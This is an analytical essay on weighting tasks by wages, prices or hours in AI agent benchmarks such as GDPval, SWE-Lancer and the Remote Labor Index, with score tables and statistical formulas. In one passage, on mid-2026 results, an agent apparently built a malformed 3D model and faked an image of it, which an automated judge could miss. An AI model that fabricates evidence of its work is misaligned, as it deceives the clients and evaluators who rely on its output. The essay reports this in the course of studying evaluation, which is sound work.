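The public tasks in Agents' Last Exam include a group of 55, one per subdomain, so the pass rate on this group counts subdomains equally. On it, the researchers' own agent software passed 23.6% of tasks and OpenAI's Codex passed 22.7%, both running GPT-5.5. Over all the public tasks, where some subdomains have more tasks than others, Codex led by 24.0% to 23.0%. The order changed when tasks rather than subdomains counted equally, but the differences are too small to say which agent is better.

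Performance varied a lot between fields. In the June 2026 results, the average partial-credit scores of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 were roughly 55% to 85% in computational mathematics and in agriculture and environment, and below 25% in education. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 38.2% of 147 public tasks on *Agents' Last Exam*, a later leaderboard from Snorkel AI, which helped fund the benchmark.

Sun and colleagues hope that progress on their benchmark will start to show up as real economic change, with "GDP-relevant impact". However, they don't use economic size to choose fields or calculate scores. A higher pass rate may well mean that agents can do more valuable work, but it doesn't show how much more.

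### Composite indexes add another set of weights

Many people encounter GDPval's tasks only as part of a larger score. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes an Intelligence Index that combines several benchmarks and included GDPval-AA from January to October 2026. An occupation's weight in the index is roughly its weight in the benchmark times the benchmark's weight in the index. In June 2026, GDPval-AA made up 20% of the index, more than any other component, so each of the 44 occupations accounted for about 0.45%.

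The same multiplication applies to tasks. A GDPval task made up about 0.09% of the June index. Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line, made up 16% of the index with 89 tasks, or 0.18% per task. Each of its tasks therefore counted about twice as much as a GDPval task, although Terminal-Bench had less weight overall.

The index also has to convert an Elo rating into points. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, the conversion is

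component score = (Elo − 500) / 2000

with the result kept between 0 and 1. Human experts, at 1000, get 0.25. Claude Fable 5, at 1818, gets 0.66, which was worth 13.2 of its 60 index points in June. With a weight of 20%, another 100 Elo points add one point to the index. If the divisor were 1000 instead, they would add two, so the conversion works as a weight as well.

These weights change for reasons unrelated to the labor market. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis cut the weight of GDPval-AA in its index to 10%. GDPval's 220 tasks are public, and Artificial Analysis (2026) explained that it was shifting weight to private test sets because they are harder for AI companies to game. In October it removed GDPval-AA. The index still includes GDP.pdf, an unrelated test of reading long professional documents, at 5%. It now counts four categories equally, with 25% each for knowledge work, coding,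 science and general ability.

Artificial Analysis does use occupational information in its indexes for particular professions. Its *Capability Indexes Methodology* weights abilities by how often real tasks in a field require them, using a classification similar to O*NET's. In August 2026, GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase, the company's own test of long office projects, together made up 30% of the finance and accounting index. AA-Briefcase now makes up the whole 30%. Frequency is a reasonable way to describe what a profession does, but it differs from economic value. An accountant may read long documents every day but earn most of the firm's fees from a few difficult judgments.

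## The case for weighting by what clients paid

The accounting firm's invoices would show how much those few difficult judgments bring in. An invoice records the price a client agreed to pay for one finished piece of work. A salary averages over everything a person does in a job, and OEWS then averages salaries over everyone in the occupation.

Prices are most useful for comparing tasks within one occupation. Wage bills can determine how much software development counts relative to law, but they can't separate a small bug fix from a feature that takes months, because both belong to software development. GDPval's estimated prices value every hour of a lawyer's time equally. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance software jobs, payouts ranged from $50 to $32,000, so under payout weighting the highest-paid job counts 640 times as much as the lowest-paid.

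Freelance jobs also suit pass-or-fail scoring, because a partly finished logo is of little use to the client who ordered it. Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing AI, said it built the Remote Labor Index from freelance projects because each has a brief, a price and a deliverable, so researchers can give an agent the whole job and judge whether a client would accept the result.

### SWE-Lancer

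OpenAI released SWE-Lancer in February 2025. *Introducing the SWE-Lancer benchmark* (Miserendino, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 1,400 software jobs from Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. The jobs paid $1 million in total.

Some of the tasks are engineering work, in which the agent gets a description of a problem and the unfixed code, and has to write the fix. Professional engineers wrote tests that operate the finished application as a user would, and other engineers reviewed each set of tests three times. The Decoder describes a $1,000 job to fix a bug that made a user's picture differ from page to page. The test logs in, uploads a profile picture and checks how it looks from another account. Cheaper jobs included removing redundant requests to a server, and more complex ones included video playback that had to work on the web, phones and desktop computers.

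In the managerial tasks, the agent reads several freelancers' proposals for solving a problem and picks one. It earns the money if it picks the same proposal as the manager who originally handled the job, so it can earn some money by guessing. If every task had four proposals, an agent that chose at random would earn about a quarter of the managerial money.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model now long outdated, did best in the first tests. It solved 26.2% of the engineering tasks and made the right choice in 44.9% of the managerial ones. It would have earned $208,050 out of $500,800, or 41.5%, on the public part of the benchmark, SWE-Lancer Diamond, and over $400,000 on the full set. Its share of the money is much closer to its managerial success rate than to its engineering one, so a large part of these earnings probably came from choosing between other people's proposals, which is likely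 not what readers imagine when they hear that a model earned $400,000 as a freelance programmer.

### From dollars to percentages

OpenAI later used SWE-Lancer in its system cards, which report safety tests of new models. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), published a week after the benchmark, lists SWE-Lancer among the tests of how well a model can work autonomously.

OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) reports both units. The company published the card in April and recalculated the SWE-Lancer results in July, after correcting dataset problems that had affected the dollar totals. The new version also removed the need for an internet connection, which had made scores vary from run to run. The maximum payout on Diamond fell to $453,800, $47,000 less than in February. OpenAI stressed that dollars earned are the amounts freelancers actually received, not estimates.

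Which version of o3 did better depended on whether the score counted tasks solved or dollars earned. A research version that could browse the web, and that OpenAI had not trained to refuse harmful requests, solved 55% of the engineering tasks, more than any other model, and earned $76,250. The version that OpenAI was preparing to launch, tested without browsing, solved fewer tasks but earned $86,100, 13% more, so it must have done better on the higher-paying tasks. Both results are averages of three runs.

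In August 2025 OpenAI reported GPT-5's results in different units for different audiences. *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) gives dollars: $112,000 for GPT-5, $86,000 for o3, $66,000 for o4-mini and $34,000 for the older GPT-4.1. The GPT-5 system card gives the share of tasks that each model solved at the first attempt and doesn't mention dollars. Both documents cover only the engineering tasks. The announcement doesn't give the maximum that a model could have earned, which makes $112,000 hard to interpret. It is 25% of $453,800, but that total includes the managerial tasks, so GPT-5's share of the engineering money was higher.

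Later announcements contain only percentages. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) reports that the new model solved 79.9% of the engineering tasks, up from 66.3% for its predecessor. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (February 2026) reports 81.4% for that model, compared with 76.0% for GPT-5.2-Codex and 74.6% for GPT-5.2. The engineering score roughly tripled in a year, though the comparison with Claude 3.5 Sonnet is inexact because the dataset was revised.

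OpenAI didn't explain why it stopped reporting dollar amounts. A percentage is easier to read, since everyone knows that the maximum is 100, but it leaves out what clients paid, which is what made SWE-Lancer unusual. If a model solves 80% of the tasks, the unsolved ones account for a third of the money if they paid twice as much on average as the solved ones, but only a ninth if they paid half as much.

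### How the Remote Labor Index collects and judges projects

SWE-Lancer's prices all come from one profession. *Remote Labor Index* applies the same idea to game development, architecture, product design, animation, audio production, data analysis and other work. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected its 240 projects, in 23 categories, for the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI.

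The researchers began with Upwork's list of 64 categories because O*NET's classification fitted freelance work less well. They dropped work that needs someone on site, such as local photography, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also dropped work that evaluators can't easily check in a web browser, such as server-side programming. They then posted a job advertisement for each of the 43 remaining categories.

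The 358 freelancers the researchers hired had completed an average of 89 earlier jobs. The researchers bought 550 samples of past work from them at an average of $41 each, which paid for a copy of the work and is unrelated to the price of the original job. After review, 207 of the projects came from this source. Another 33 came from professionals whose work the researchers found elsewhere online, and seven came from freelancers hired for unusual kinds of work. These add up to 247, so a final round of cuts presumably removed seven.

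Each project consists of a brief, the input files and the finished work of a human professional, who also reported the price and the time it took. The mean price is $632.60 and the median $200. The mean time is 28.9 hours and the median 11.5. The projects cost $143,991 in total, which is $600 each rather than $632.60, so the published mean and total probably cover slightly different sets of projects.

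The mean price is three times the median because a few projects cost far more than the rest. Prices run from $9 to $22,500, according to Neurohive's *Remote Labor Index*, a summary of the paper. The most expensive project accounts for 15.6% of the total.

Neurohive also reports a correlation of 0.785 between price and working time, on logarithmic scales, so differences in working time account for about 62% (0.785²) of the variation in prices. Weighting the projects by hours would therefore have given fairly similar weights. The remaining variation comes from differences in hourly pay. Wage statistics would capture some of this, because architects earn more per hour than data-entry clerks, but not the part that depends on the particular job or freelancer, including the lower rates that freelancers in poorer countries often charge.

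To test an agent, the researchers give it the brief and the input files. Three human evaluators compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. The researchers first tried detailed checklists, but a design could satisfy every item and still look amateurish. Evaluators now judge the work as a whole. They have up to 20 minutes and take 11.4 minutes on average.

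Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this doesn't show that they could agree on which projects had succeeded. Almost every deliverable failed in the 2025 tests, and two evaluators who each accepted 3% of the work at random would agree about 94% of the time because both would reject nearly everything. The researchers did audit every deliverable that evaluators had accepted, because a single mistaken acceptance can noticeably change a measure based on money.

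### Automation rate, dollars earned and autoflation

The same judgments can produce several scores. For each project i, let p(i) be the price of the human's work, and let z(i) be 1 if evaluators accepted the agent's work and 0 if they didn't. With N projects,

automation rate = Σ z(i) / N

dollars earned = Σ p(i) × z(i)

The automation rate counts all 240 projects equally, so each makes up 0.42% of the score. A payout-weighted score divides the dollars earned by the $143,991 total. Neither measure gives partial credit. One agent delivered an 8-second video when the client had asked for 8 minutes and scored zero, the same as it would have scored for a video that was almost good enough.

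Mazeika and colleagues call their third measure autoflation. It is the percentage by which AI lowers the cost of buying all the projects:

autoflation = 1 − Σ min(p(i), a(i)) / Σ p(i)

Here a(i) is the cost of running the cheapest AI agent that completed project i. If no agent completed it, a(i) is infinite, so the buyer pays the human price. The measure resembles a consumer price index, which tracks the cost of a fixed basket of goods.

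Suppose a benchmark has three projects, priced at $100, $200 and $900. One agent completes the $200 project at a cost of $2, another completes the $100 project for $5, and neither can do the third. Then

autoflation = 1 − (5 + 2 + 900) / 1,200 ≈ 24.4%

Both agents have an automation rate of 33.3%, but one earned $200 (16.7% of the money) and the other earned $100 (8.3%). Autoflation is higher than either share because the buyer can use a different agent for each project.

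The real figures from October 2025 show the same pattern. Neurohive reports autoflation of 4%, while the best single agent, Manus, earned 1.2% of the money. The seven agent setups in the paper's results earned $6,626 in total, or 4.6% of the money, but that total counts a project once for every agent that completed it, whereas autoflation counts each project only once. If both figures cover the same setups, autoflation as high as 4% means that the agents mostly succeeded at different projects.

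Unlike GDPval's formula, Autoflation leaves out the cost of failed attempts and of the time spent finding out which attempts failed. These costs could have wiped out nearly all the savings in 2025. Running an agent cost $2.34 per project on average, or $562 for all 240. If a client took 11.4 minutes to check each result, as the evaluators did, and valued that time at the projects' average rate of about $22 an hour, checking would cost another $1,000. Manus completed projects worth $1,720, so the client would save about $160, or 0.1% of the original cost.

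### Six projects against five

The published automation rates match whole numbers of projects out of 240, so readers can use the paper's results to calculate the average price of the projects each agent completed. GPT-5 appears twice because the researchers ran it with two kinds of software, one for typing commands and one for operating a desktop with a mouse and keyboard.

| Agent | Projects completed | Automation rate | Dollars earned | Share of the money | Average price per completed project |
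|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 6 | 2.5% | $1,720 | 1.2% | $287 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 2.1% | $1,280 | 0.9% | $256 |
| Grok 4 | 5 | 2.1% | $858 | 0.6% | $172 |
| GPT-5 (commands) | 4 | 1.7% | $1,180 | 0.8% | $295 |
| ChatGPT agent | 3 | 1.3% | $520 | 0.4% | $173 |
| GPT-5 (desktop) | 2 | 0.8% | $858 | 0.6% | $429 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 0.8% | $210 | 0.1% | $105 |

Manus ranks first by both automation rate and earnings, but the order below it changes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 tie on automation rate, but Sonnet earned 49% more. GPT-5 with typed commands completed one project fewer than Grok 4 but earned $322 more. With the desktop software, GPT-5 completed two projects and earned the same amount as Grok 4 did with five.

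These ranks depend on a few projects. Sonnet leads GPT-5 by $100, so GPT-5 would have placed second if it had completed one more project at the median price. The automation rates are uncertain too. If the 240 projects are a random sample of similar work, the standard error of Manus's 2.5% is about one percentage point, twice the gap between adjacent ranks. Dollars earned are even less stable because the projects' prices vary so much. An agent that completed only the $22,500 project would have an automation rate of 0.4%, the lowest in the table, but would have earned 13 times as much as Manus.

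Every agent's share of the money is well below its share of the projects. A few successes unrelated to price would usually produce this pattern, because half the projects cost less than a third of the mean, and six projects drawn at random will usually miss the few that cost thousands of dollars. The six projects Manus completed successfully averaged $287, which is above the median price. The agents may also have been better suited to cheap work. They succeeded mostly at creative jobs, such as making sound effects for a retro video game, separating vocals from a recording, or producing advertisements and logos, along with some report writing and data visualization.

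To measure progress on projects no agent can finish yet, Mazeika and colleagues also had evaluators compare two agents' work on the same project and say which was closer to something a client would accept. They converted these comparisons into Elo ratings, with human professionals fixed at 1000. Manus got 509 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 411. ChatGPT agent came third with 454, although it was second to last in dollars earned. The ratings contain no information about money, but they draw on every project, including the failures, so they are probably a better guide than dollars earned to which of the 2025 agents was stronger.

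### From 2.5% to 41.3%

The automation rate has risen steeply since then. In mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gave that model's rate as 41.3%, or 99 of the 240 projects. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 21.3%, GPT-6 Astra 20.8% and Claude Fable 5.1 17.9%.

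Better models account for only part of the increase, because the test conditions also improved. For the mid-2026 results, the Center for AI Safety gave agents up to 24 hours per project and a desktop with more than 30 professional programs for work such as 3D modeling, video and music. It also added a second agent that critiques the first one's work as a demanding client would and sends it back for changes. The spending limit rose from $30 per project in 2025 to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5. The newer setup is arguably more realistic, since a client who hires an agent today can have most of these things too. But because the earlier models were tested without them, the 2025 results understate what those models could have done.

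Human evaluators still judge the projects. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched human decisions on earlier models. But the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work when humans accepted 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's when humans accepted 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5's 3D model was crude and malformed, and it had used an image generator to fake a picture of it. Detecting this requires opening the 3D model in the right software, which an automated judge may not do reliably.

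These reports have largely stopped including dollars earned. In July 2026, Scale Labs, the part of Scale AI that runs the evaluations, still defined dollars earned on its leaderboard page as one of four primary metrics. But the Center for AI Safety published only automation rates for the new models and plans to keep automation rate as its main measure. Anthropic's comparison also has no dollar figures, and outsiders can't work them out because 230 of the 240 projects are private.

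Fable 5.2's share of the money can be estimated roughly, though the estimate depends heavily on one project. The Center for AI Safety found that, for the models it tested in mid-2026, success did not fall, and if anything rose slightly, on projects that take humans longer. Long projects tend to be expensive, so this suggests that newer agents don't succeed only on low-priced ones. If Fable 5.2's success is unrelated to price, its expected share of the money equals its automation rate, or about $59,400. Suppose instead that it earned 41.3% of the total money from all projects except the one priced at $22,500. Its overall share would be 50% if it completed that project and 35% if it didn't. A single judgment would therefore change its share by 15 points, which is a reasonable argument for preferring the automation rate. It is a weaker argument for omitting the dollar figure, since the Center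 could publish both.

Higher spending limits also make autoflation differ more from the other two measures. In 2025 a run cost about 1% of the median project's price, so almost all of the price of a completed project counted as a saving. If a run costs $150, completing a $200 project saves only $50, and completing a $100 project saves nothing because hiring the human is cheaper. The automation rate and dollars earned still count both projects as full successes, so an agent could do better on those measures by spending more on each project while autoflation barely changed. Autoflation is probably the most useful of the three for measuring economic effect, now that running the best agents is no longer nearly free.

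### Prices without quantities

A weakness of payout weights is that they leave out how many similar jobs clients pay for, because a payout is the price of one job. A wage bill reflects both the number of workers and their pay, and the weights in Hulten's theorem also depend on both quantities and prices.

Suppose clients buy 900 bug fixes a year at $50 each and 100 new features at $500 each. They spend $45,000 on fixes and $50,000 on features, so fixes should have 47% of the weight. In a benchmark with one fix and one feature, weighted by payout, the fix would have only 9%. If the designers instead drew jobs at random from the 1,000 that clients paid for, the benchmark would have about nine fixes for every feature, and payout weights would be right on average.

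Payout weighting works only if the benchmark contains different kinds of jobs in about the same proportions as the market. The Remote Labor Index's projects took professionals about as long as a random sample of Upwork jobs, but its mix of categories may not match the market's. The researchers posted one advertisement per category, regardless of how much clients spend on it, then collected the projects freelancers offered and removed those they couldn't test. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that filtering shifted the distribution slightly but consider the result highly representative. SWE-Lancer contains only software jobs, so it can't reflect the market's mix of categories.

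A designer could combine the two kinds of data, using wage bills or a platform's total sales to decide how much each occupation counts and payouts to divide that weight among its tasks. The weight of task i in occupation d would be

w(i) = W(d) × p(i) / P(d)

where W(d) is the occupation's share of all spending and P(d) is the sum of the prices of its tasks in the benchmark. This uses prices where they are most informative, to distinguish a bug fix from a large feature, without letting the choice of sample decide how much software matters relative to architecture. It still requires a representative mix of jobs within each occupation. It also doesn't solve the problem of the $22,500 project, which would dominate its own occupation instead of the whole benchmark.

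The prices in the Remote Labor Index are also less reliable than "payout" suggests, because the professionals reported them themselves. For the 33 projects from elsewhere online, the researchers asked the creators what their labor had been worth, which may differ from what a client paid. None of the prices is adjusted for inflation, so a project from five years ago gets somewhat less weight than an identical one from last year. SWE-Lancer's prices are better evidence of what clients paid, since OpenAI describes them as the actual payments.

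The Remote Labor Index also doesn't test everything a client pays for. It leaves out projects that require talking to the client, as well as teamwork such as project management. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, expect AI systems that score higher on it to be more useful in practice, but point out that its tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. They conclude that even high scores would not mean that AI can take over whole digital professions. A client who pays $200 for a logo often gets answers to questions and a round of changes as well. An agent in the benchmark receives a complete brief, submits its files once and, if the evaluators accept them, gets credit for the full $200.

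## How much the choice of weights changes the score

Manus completed projects in the Remote Labor Index that cost less than average, so it earned a smaller share of the money than the share of projects it completed. The same reasoning gives a formula for the gap between any weighted score and the unweighted score.

### The covariance identity

Let p(i) be the quantity that sets the weight of task i, such as its price or the hours it takes, and let s(i) be the system's success on it. The weighted score is Σ p(i)s(i) / Σ p(i), which equals the average of p × s divided by the average of p. The covariance of p and s is the average of their products minus the product of their averages. Substituting that gives

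weighted score − equally counted score = Cov(p, s) / mean(p)

The formula works for occupations as well as tasks. In the imaginary economy of programmers, clerks and a security researcher, the average occupation has 20.3 workers and the average success rate is 73.3%. Multiplying workers by success rate in each occupation and averaging the results gives 1,130, while the product of the two averages is 1,491. The covariance is the first figure minus the second, or −361. Dividing it by 20.3 gives −17.8 points, which is the difference between the equally weighted score of 73.3% and the employment-weighted score of 55.6%.

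If success is unrelated to the weights, the covariance is zero and weighting changes nothing, however unequal the weights are. The identity can also be written as

difference = r × CV × SD(s)

where r is the correlation between weight and success, CV is the standard deviation of p divided by its mean, and SD(s) is the standard deviation of success. For GDPval's public tasks, the CV of the dollar values is 1.50. If a model passes 40% of tasks and fails the rest, SD(s) is 0.49, so a correlation of only −0.1 lowers the score by about 7 points when tasks count by value.

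### Why dollar weights often lower the score

Expensive tasks are usually long, and long tasks give an agent more chances to make a mistake that spoils the result. On GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues found that models won most often on tasks of up to two hours and steadily less often on longer ones. Success is then negatively correlated with value, so weighting by value lowers the score.

OmegaUse-OfficeVal, the benchmark of 100 office tasks, makes it possible to measure the effect. Zhou and colleagues published scores weighted by time and by price, but without dividing by the total weight, so their price-weighted score for people is 144.61 on tasks marked out of 100. Dividing by the average time (2.324 hours) or the average price ($6.856) puts all the scores on one scale:

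| | Equal counting | Weighted by time | Weighted by price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human workers | 27.8 | 23.4 | 21.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 17.9 | 13.0 | 13.6 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 17.5 | 14.9 | 15.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17.0 | 13.5 | 14.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.5 | 11.7 | 11.6 |
| MiniMax M3 | 13.8 | 13.3 | 11.2 |

Every score, including the human one, drops with either kind of weight because the expensive tasks were harder for both people and models. The human score uses the best submission for each task from at least two junior workers. Relative to people, the models do no worse when tasks are weighted by price. Qwen3.7-Plus rises from 63% of the human score to 74%, and GLM-5.2 stays at about 65%. A lower dollar-weighted score therefore doesn't necessarily mean AI is further behind people on valuable work.

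The link between task length and failure may also weaken as agents improve, since the Remote Labor Index showed no such link in mid-2026. Without that link, the covariance should be close to zero and the two scores should be similar.

### Why wage weights can raise it

Weighting by pay can instead raise the score, because AI is better suited to office work than to manual work, and office work pays more on average. Bouquet and Sheffi measured this effect for the United States in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work* (2026). They first needed to know how workers divide their time among tasks, which neither O*NET nor OEWS reports directly.

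O*NET asks workers whether a task is part of their job and, if so, how often they do it. Bouquet and Sheffi converted each of the seven possible frequency answers into a number of times per year, from 1 for the rarest to 260 for daily and 2,080 for hourly or more. They averaged these numbers over all workers in the occupation, counting those who never do the task as zero. A task's share of the job is its average divided by the sum of the averages for all tasks in the job. For example, farm labor contractors supervise workers about 471 times a year out of roughly 1,960 task occurrences, so supervision makes up 24% of the job.

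Calculating task shares from frequency treats every occurrence of every task in a job as equally long. A yearly audit that takes a week counts the same as one five-minute check. Bouquet and Sheffi tested this assumption by recalculating the shares with non-routine tasks taking longer than routine ones. The original shares explain 86% of the variation in the corrected shares if non-routine tasks take twice as long, and 56% if they take five times as long. The shares are probably good enough for national totals, but benchmark designers should be wary of using them to weight an individual task.

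Bouquet and Sheffi then multiplied the shares by each occupation's employment, in full-time equivalents, and by its total pay. They combined the results with ratings of whether language models could at least halve the time a task takes, taken from *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 paper by Eloundou and colleagues. Tasks that software built on language models could speed up this much account for about 52% of the wage bill but only 42% of employment. For a yes-or-no measure like this one, the covariance identity implies that the wage-bill share divided by the employment share equals the average pay for these tasks divided by the average pay for all work. These tasks therefore pay over 20% more than average per full-time worker. The 10-point gap comes entirely from differences in pay between occupations, because Bouquet and Sheffi assign the same pay to every hour within an occupation.

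These figures describe which tasks such software might speed up, not which ones an agent can complete. But they show that the effect of weighting by dollars depends on what is weighted. Weighting occupations by pay can raise a score while weighting the tasks within each occupation by price lowers it.

Sometimes even quite different weights hardly matter. Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026), in *Joules-to-GDP*, ran GLM 5.2 on GDPval's public tasks and gave each sector a weight equal to its share of GDP, which they divided among its occupations by employment. The model's win-or-tie rate ranged from 28% in healthcare to 96% in personal care and service. Their results for 13 categories of occupation are enough to calculate approximate totals under other weights:

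| Weighting | Win-or-tie rate |
|---|---|
| 13 categories counted equally | 59.1% |
| Sector GDP, divided by employment | 58.0% |
| 44 occupations counted equally | 57.5% |
| Employment | 55.7% |

The totals differ by less than four points because the large categories include both strong and weak results. The model won or tied 79% of the time in management, which has the most workers, but only 38% of the time in office support, which has the second most. The individual rates are uncertain. For example, the 95% interval for healthcare is 8% to 63%. The judge was also an AI model, and it agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons.

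Zeinali and colleagues left wages out of their occupation weights because they had already used wages to value the tasks. Suppose two occupations employ the same number of people and one pays twice as much per hour. Weighting by wage bill doubles the higher-paid occupation's weight, and valuing its tasks at hours times wage doubles it again, so an hour of its work counts four times as much as an hour of the other's. The combined formula in the previous section avoids this because it uses prices only to divide a fixed weight among the tasks within each occupation.

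### The effective number of tasks

Weighting also makes a score less precise, even when it leaves the expected score unchanged. A benchmark's tasks are a sample of the work it is meant to represent, and a different sample would give a somewhat different score. If each result has variance σ², the average of n equally counted results has variance σ²/n. With weights w(i) that sum to one, the variance is σ² × Σ w(i)². The effective number of tasks is the number of equally counted tasks that would give the same variance:

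effective number = 1 / Σ w(i)² = n / (1 + CV²)

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) gives both forms of this formula. For GDPval, the calculation needs only the mean and standard deviation of the task values. Patwardhan and colleagues give two averages for the public tasks, $361 in their cost analysis and $398 in a table of summary statistics. The second comes with a standard deviation:

| | Public set | Full set |
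|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 220 | 1,320 |
| Mean value | $398.46 | $391.44 |
| Standard deviation | $599.45 | $1,296.67 |
| CV | 1.50 | 3.31 |
| Effective number, weighted by value | 67 | 110 |
| Standard error, equal counting | 3.4 points | 1.4 points |
| Standard error, weighted by value | 6.1 points | 4.8 points |

The standard errors assume pass-or-fail results and a success rate of 50%. The full set has six times as many tasks as the public set, but its effective number of tasks is only 1.6 times as large. A score from all 1,320 tasks weighted by value is less precise than one from the 220 public tasks weighted equally.

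The most expensive task in the full set, at $32,029, accounts for about 6% of the dollars but 42% of the sum of squared weights. Without it, the effective number of tasks would rise from 110 to about 168.

Losses this large are unusual. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) used the same measure, known as the Kish effective sample size, in 120 weighted comparisons of language models. The effective number was typically about 90% of the actual number, and the lowest was 14%. For GDPval, it would be 31% of the actual number in the public set and 8% in the full set.

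The formula is approximate because it assumes that results on different tasks are independent and equally variable. If a model fails almost every expensive task, for instance, its results on those tasks vary little, and the weighted score is more precise than the formula predicts. *Measuring GEO Visibility* (2026) derives a similar formula for samples of prompts and warns against treating it as universal. The formula also doesn't apply when the goal is only to find out how much a model earned on these particular tasks.

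A designer who wants a dollar-weighted score can avoid most of the loss in the effective number of tasks by including more expensive tasks. If each task's chance of selection is proportional to its dollar value, the unweighted average score on the selected tasks estimates the dollar-weighted score, and 220 tasks have an effective number of 220. The drawback is that expensive tasks take longer to write and grade.

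Without such sampling, even a benchmark that covered the whole economy would have this problem. Bouquet and Sheffi divided the wage bill among 8,491 tasks and found that the top 1% of tasks account for 22.6% of it, the top 5% for 51.2% and the top 10% for 66.3%. A benchmark with one test for each task, weighted by wage bill, would have an effective number of tests of at most about 1,100.

### When two models swap ranks

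Suppose model A leads model B when tasks count equally, and let d(i) be A's success on task i minus B's. Applying the identity to d gives

A's weighted lead = A's equally counted lead + Cov(p, d) / mean(p)

B overtakes A if the second term is negative and larger in magnitude than A's original lead, which requires B to do relatively better on the tasks with more weight. On OmegaUse-OfficeVal, GLM-5.2 leads Qwen3.7-Plus by 0.4 points when all tasks count equally. Price weighting lowers GLM-5.2's score by 4.3 points and Qwen3.7-Plus's by only 2.0, which puts Qwen3.7-Plus 1.9 points ahead. The two would tie at a blend of 83% equal weights and 17% price weights, and a larger share of price weights would put Qwen3.7-Plus ahead.

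In a pass-or-fail benchmark, an agent that completes fewer tasks than another can still rank higher by dollars earned if the average payout of its completed tasks is high enough. This happened with GPT-5 and Grok 4 on the Remote Labor Index.

If agent A does at least as well as agent B on every task, no choice of weights can put B ahead. The same is true if A does at least as well in every occupation, provided that the scores within each occupation stay fixed. If there are two occupations, and A is ahead by 6 points in the first and behind by 10 in the second, A leads overall as long as the second has less than 37.5% of the weight (6/16). Reporting this break-even weight is more useful to readers than naming a winner, because they can compare it with the weight they consider reasonable.

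*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tests how well language models can stand in for people answering surveys. Under one alternative set of weights, the language models' ranking had a correlation of only 0.50 with the default ranking, where 1 would mean an identical order. But a statistical model fitted to the respondents' own answers beat every language model under all the weights tried.

Many swaps in rank are probably noise. If two evenly matched models get different results on 30% of GDPval's public tasks, the standard error of the gap between their scores is about 3.7 points when tasks count equally and 6.7 points when they are weighted by value. GLM-5.2's 0.4-point lead on 100 office tasks is too small to show that it was ahead in the first place.

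### What a benchmark should publish

Readers can apply their own weights if the benchmark publishes one row per task, with the occupation code, the price, the hours a person needed and each model's result. The rows should also show whether the price is a payment or an estimate. Zhou and colleagues released the price and time for every task in OmegaUse-OfficeVal, along with the tasks and the grading code.

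The Remote Labor Index keeps most of its projects private so that developers can't train on them, but that is a poor reason to withhold these rows. A row with a price, a category and a list of passes and fails would reveal almost nothing about what the project asks for. If even that seemed risky, Mazeika and colleagues could publish, for each of several price bands, the number of projects, their total price and the dollars each model earned. Readers could then see whether a model's earnings came from many cheap projects or a few expensive ones.

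A benchmark that publishes a weighted score should also publish the score with all tasks counted equally, since the difference shows whether the model does better or worse on highly weighted work. Xu and colleagues say that benchmarks must state where the weights come from, whether they apply to tasks or to requirements within a task, and how they are normalized. *Causal Judge Evaluation* recommends reporting the effective sample size as a fraction of the actual sample size, along with the largest single weight. For GDPval's full set weighted by value, those figures would be 8% and 6%, so readers could see how much the score depends on a few tasks.

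Occupation codes let readers add employment and wages from OEWS themselves and update them each year. Readers who also want to weight tasks by their share of a job can use Bouquet and Sheffi's estimates, which the user pibou has posted on Hugging Face for every O*NET version since 20.1. This requires knowing which O*NET task each test item represents, so the benchmark should publish O*NET task codes too.

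## Whether a wage or a price measures the value of AI doing the work

Publishing prices and occupation codes lets readers choose their own weights, but anyone who weights by wages or payouts assumes that what a human earned for a piece of work shows what the work is worth when AI does it.

Suppose a logo is worth $1,000 to a client, and a freelancer would make it for anything above $100. They might agree on $150 or $900, depending on how many other freelancers want the job and how well each side bargains. If an AI system makes the same logo, it is worth $1,000 to the client either way, but payout weighting would count the task six times as heavily at $900 as at $150.

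### Pay depends on where the worker lives

Location affects pay even for work that people can do from anywhere. *The International Price of Remote Work* (Brinatti, Cavallo and colleagues, 2021), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, uses the profiles of about 100,000 workers in 183 countries on one of the largest websites for freelance jobs. These workers all post their hourly rates in dollars and compete for the same jobs. In 87% of the jobs for which the researchers knew both locations, the worker and the employer lived in different countries.

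Brinatti and colleagues then estimated how much of the variation in wages came from the worker's country and how much from other factors, such as occupation, experience, test scores and ratings. Country explained over a third of the variance in the December 2021 version of their paper, 31% in the November 2022 version and at least a quarter in the 2023 draft. All the other factors together explained 24% in the November 2022 version. Indian workers earned a third as much as American workers on average.

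Workers in richer countries could be better in ways the profiles don't show. Exchange rates offer a way to check, because a currency can lose value without its country's freelancers losing any skill. Brinatti and colleagues found that when a currency falls by 10% against the dollar, the dollar wages of workers there fall by about 2%. This suggests remote pay partly follows what people could earn locally.

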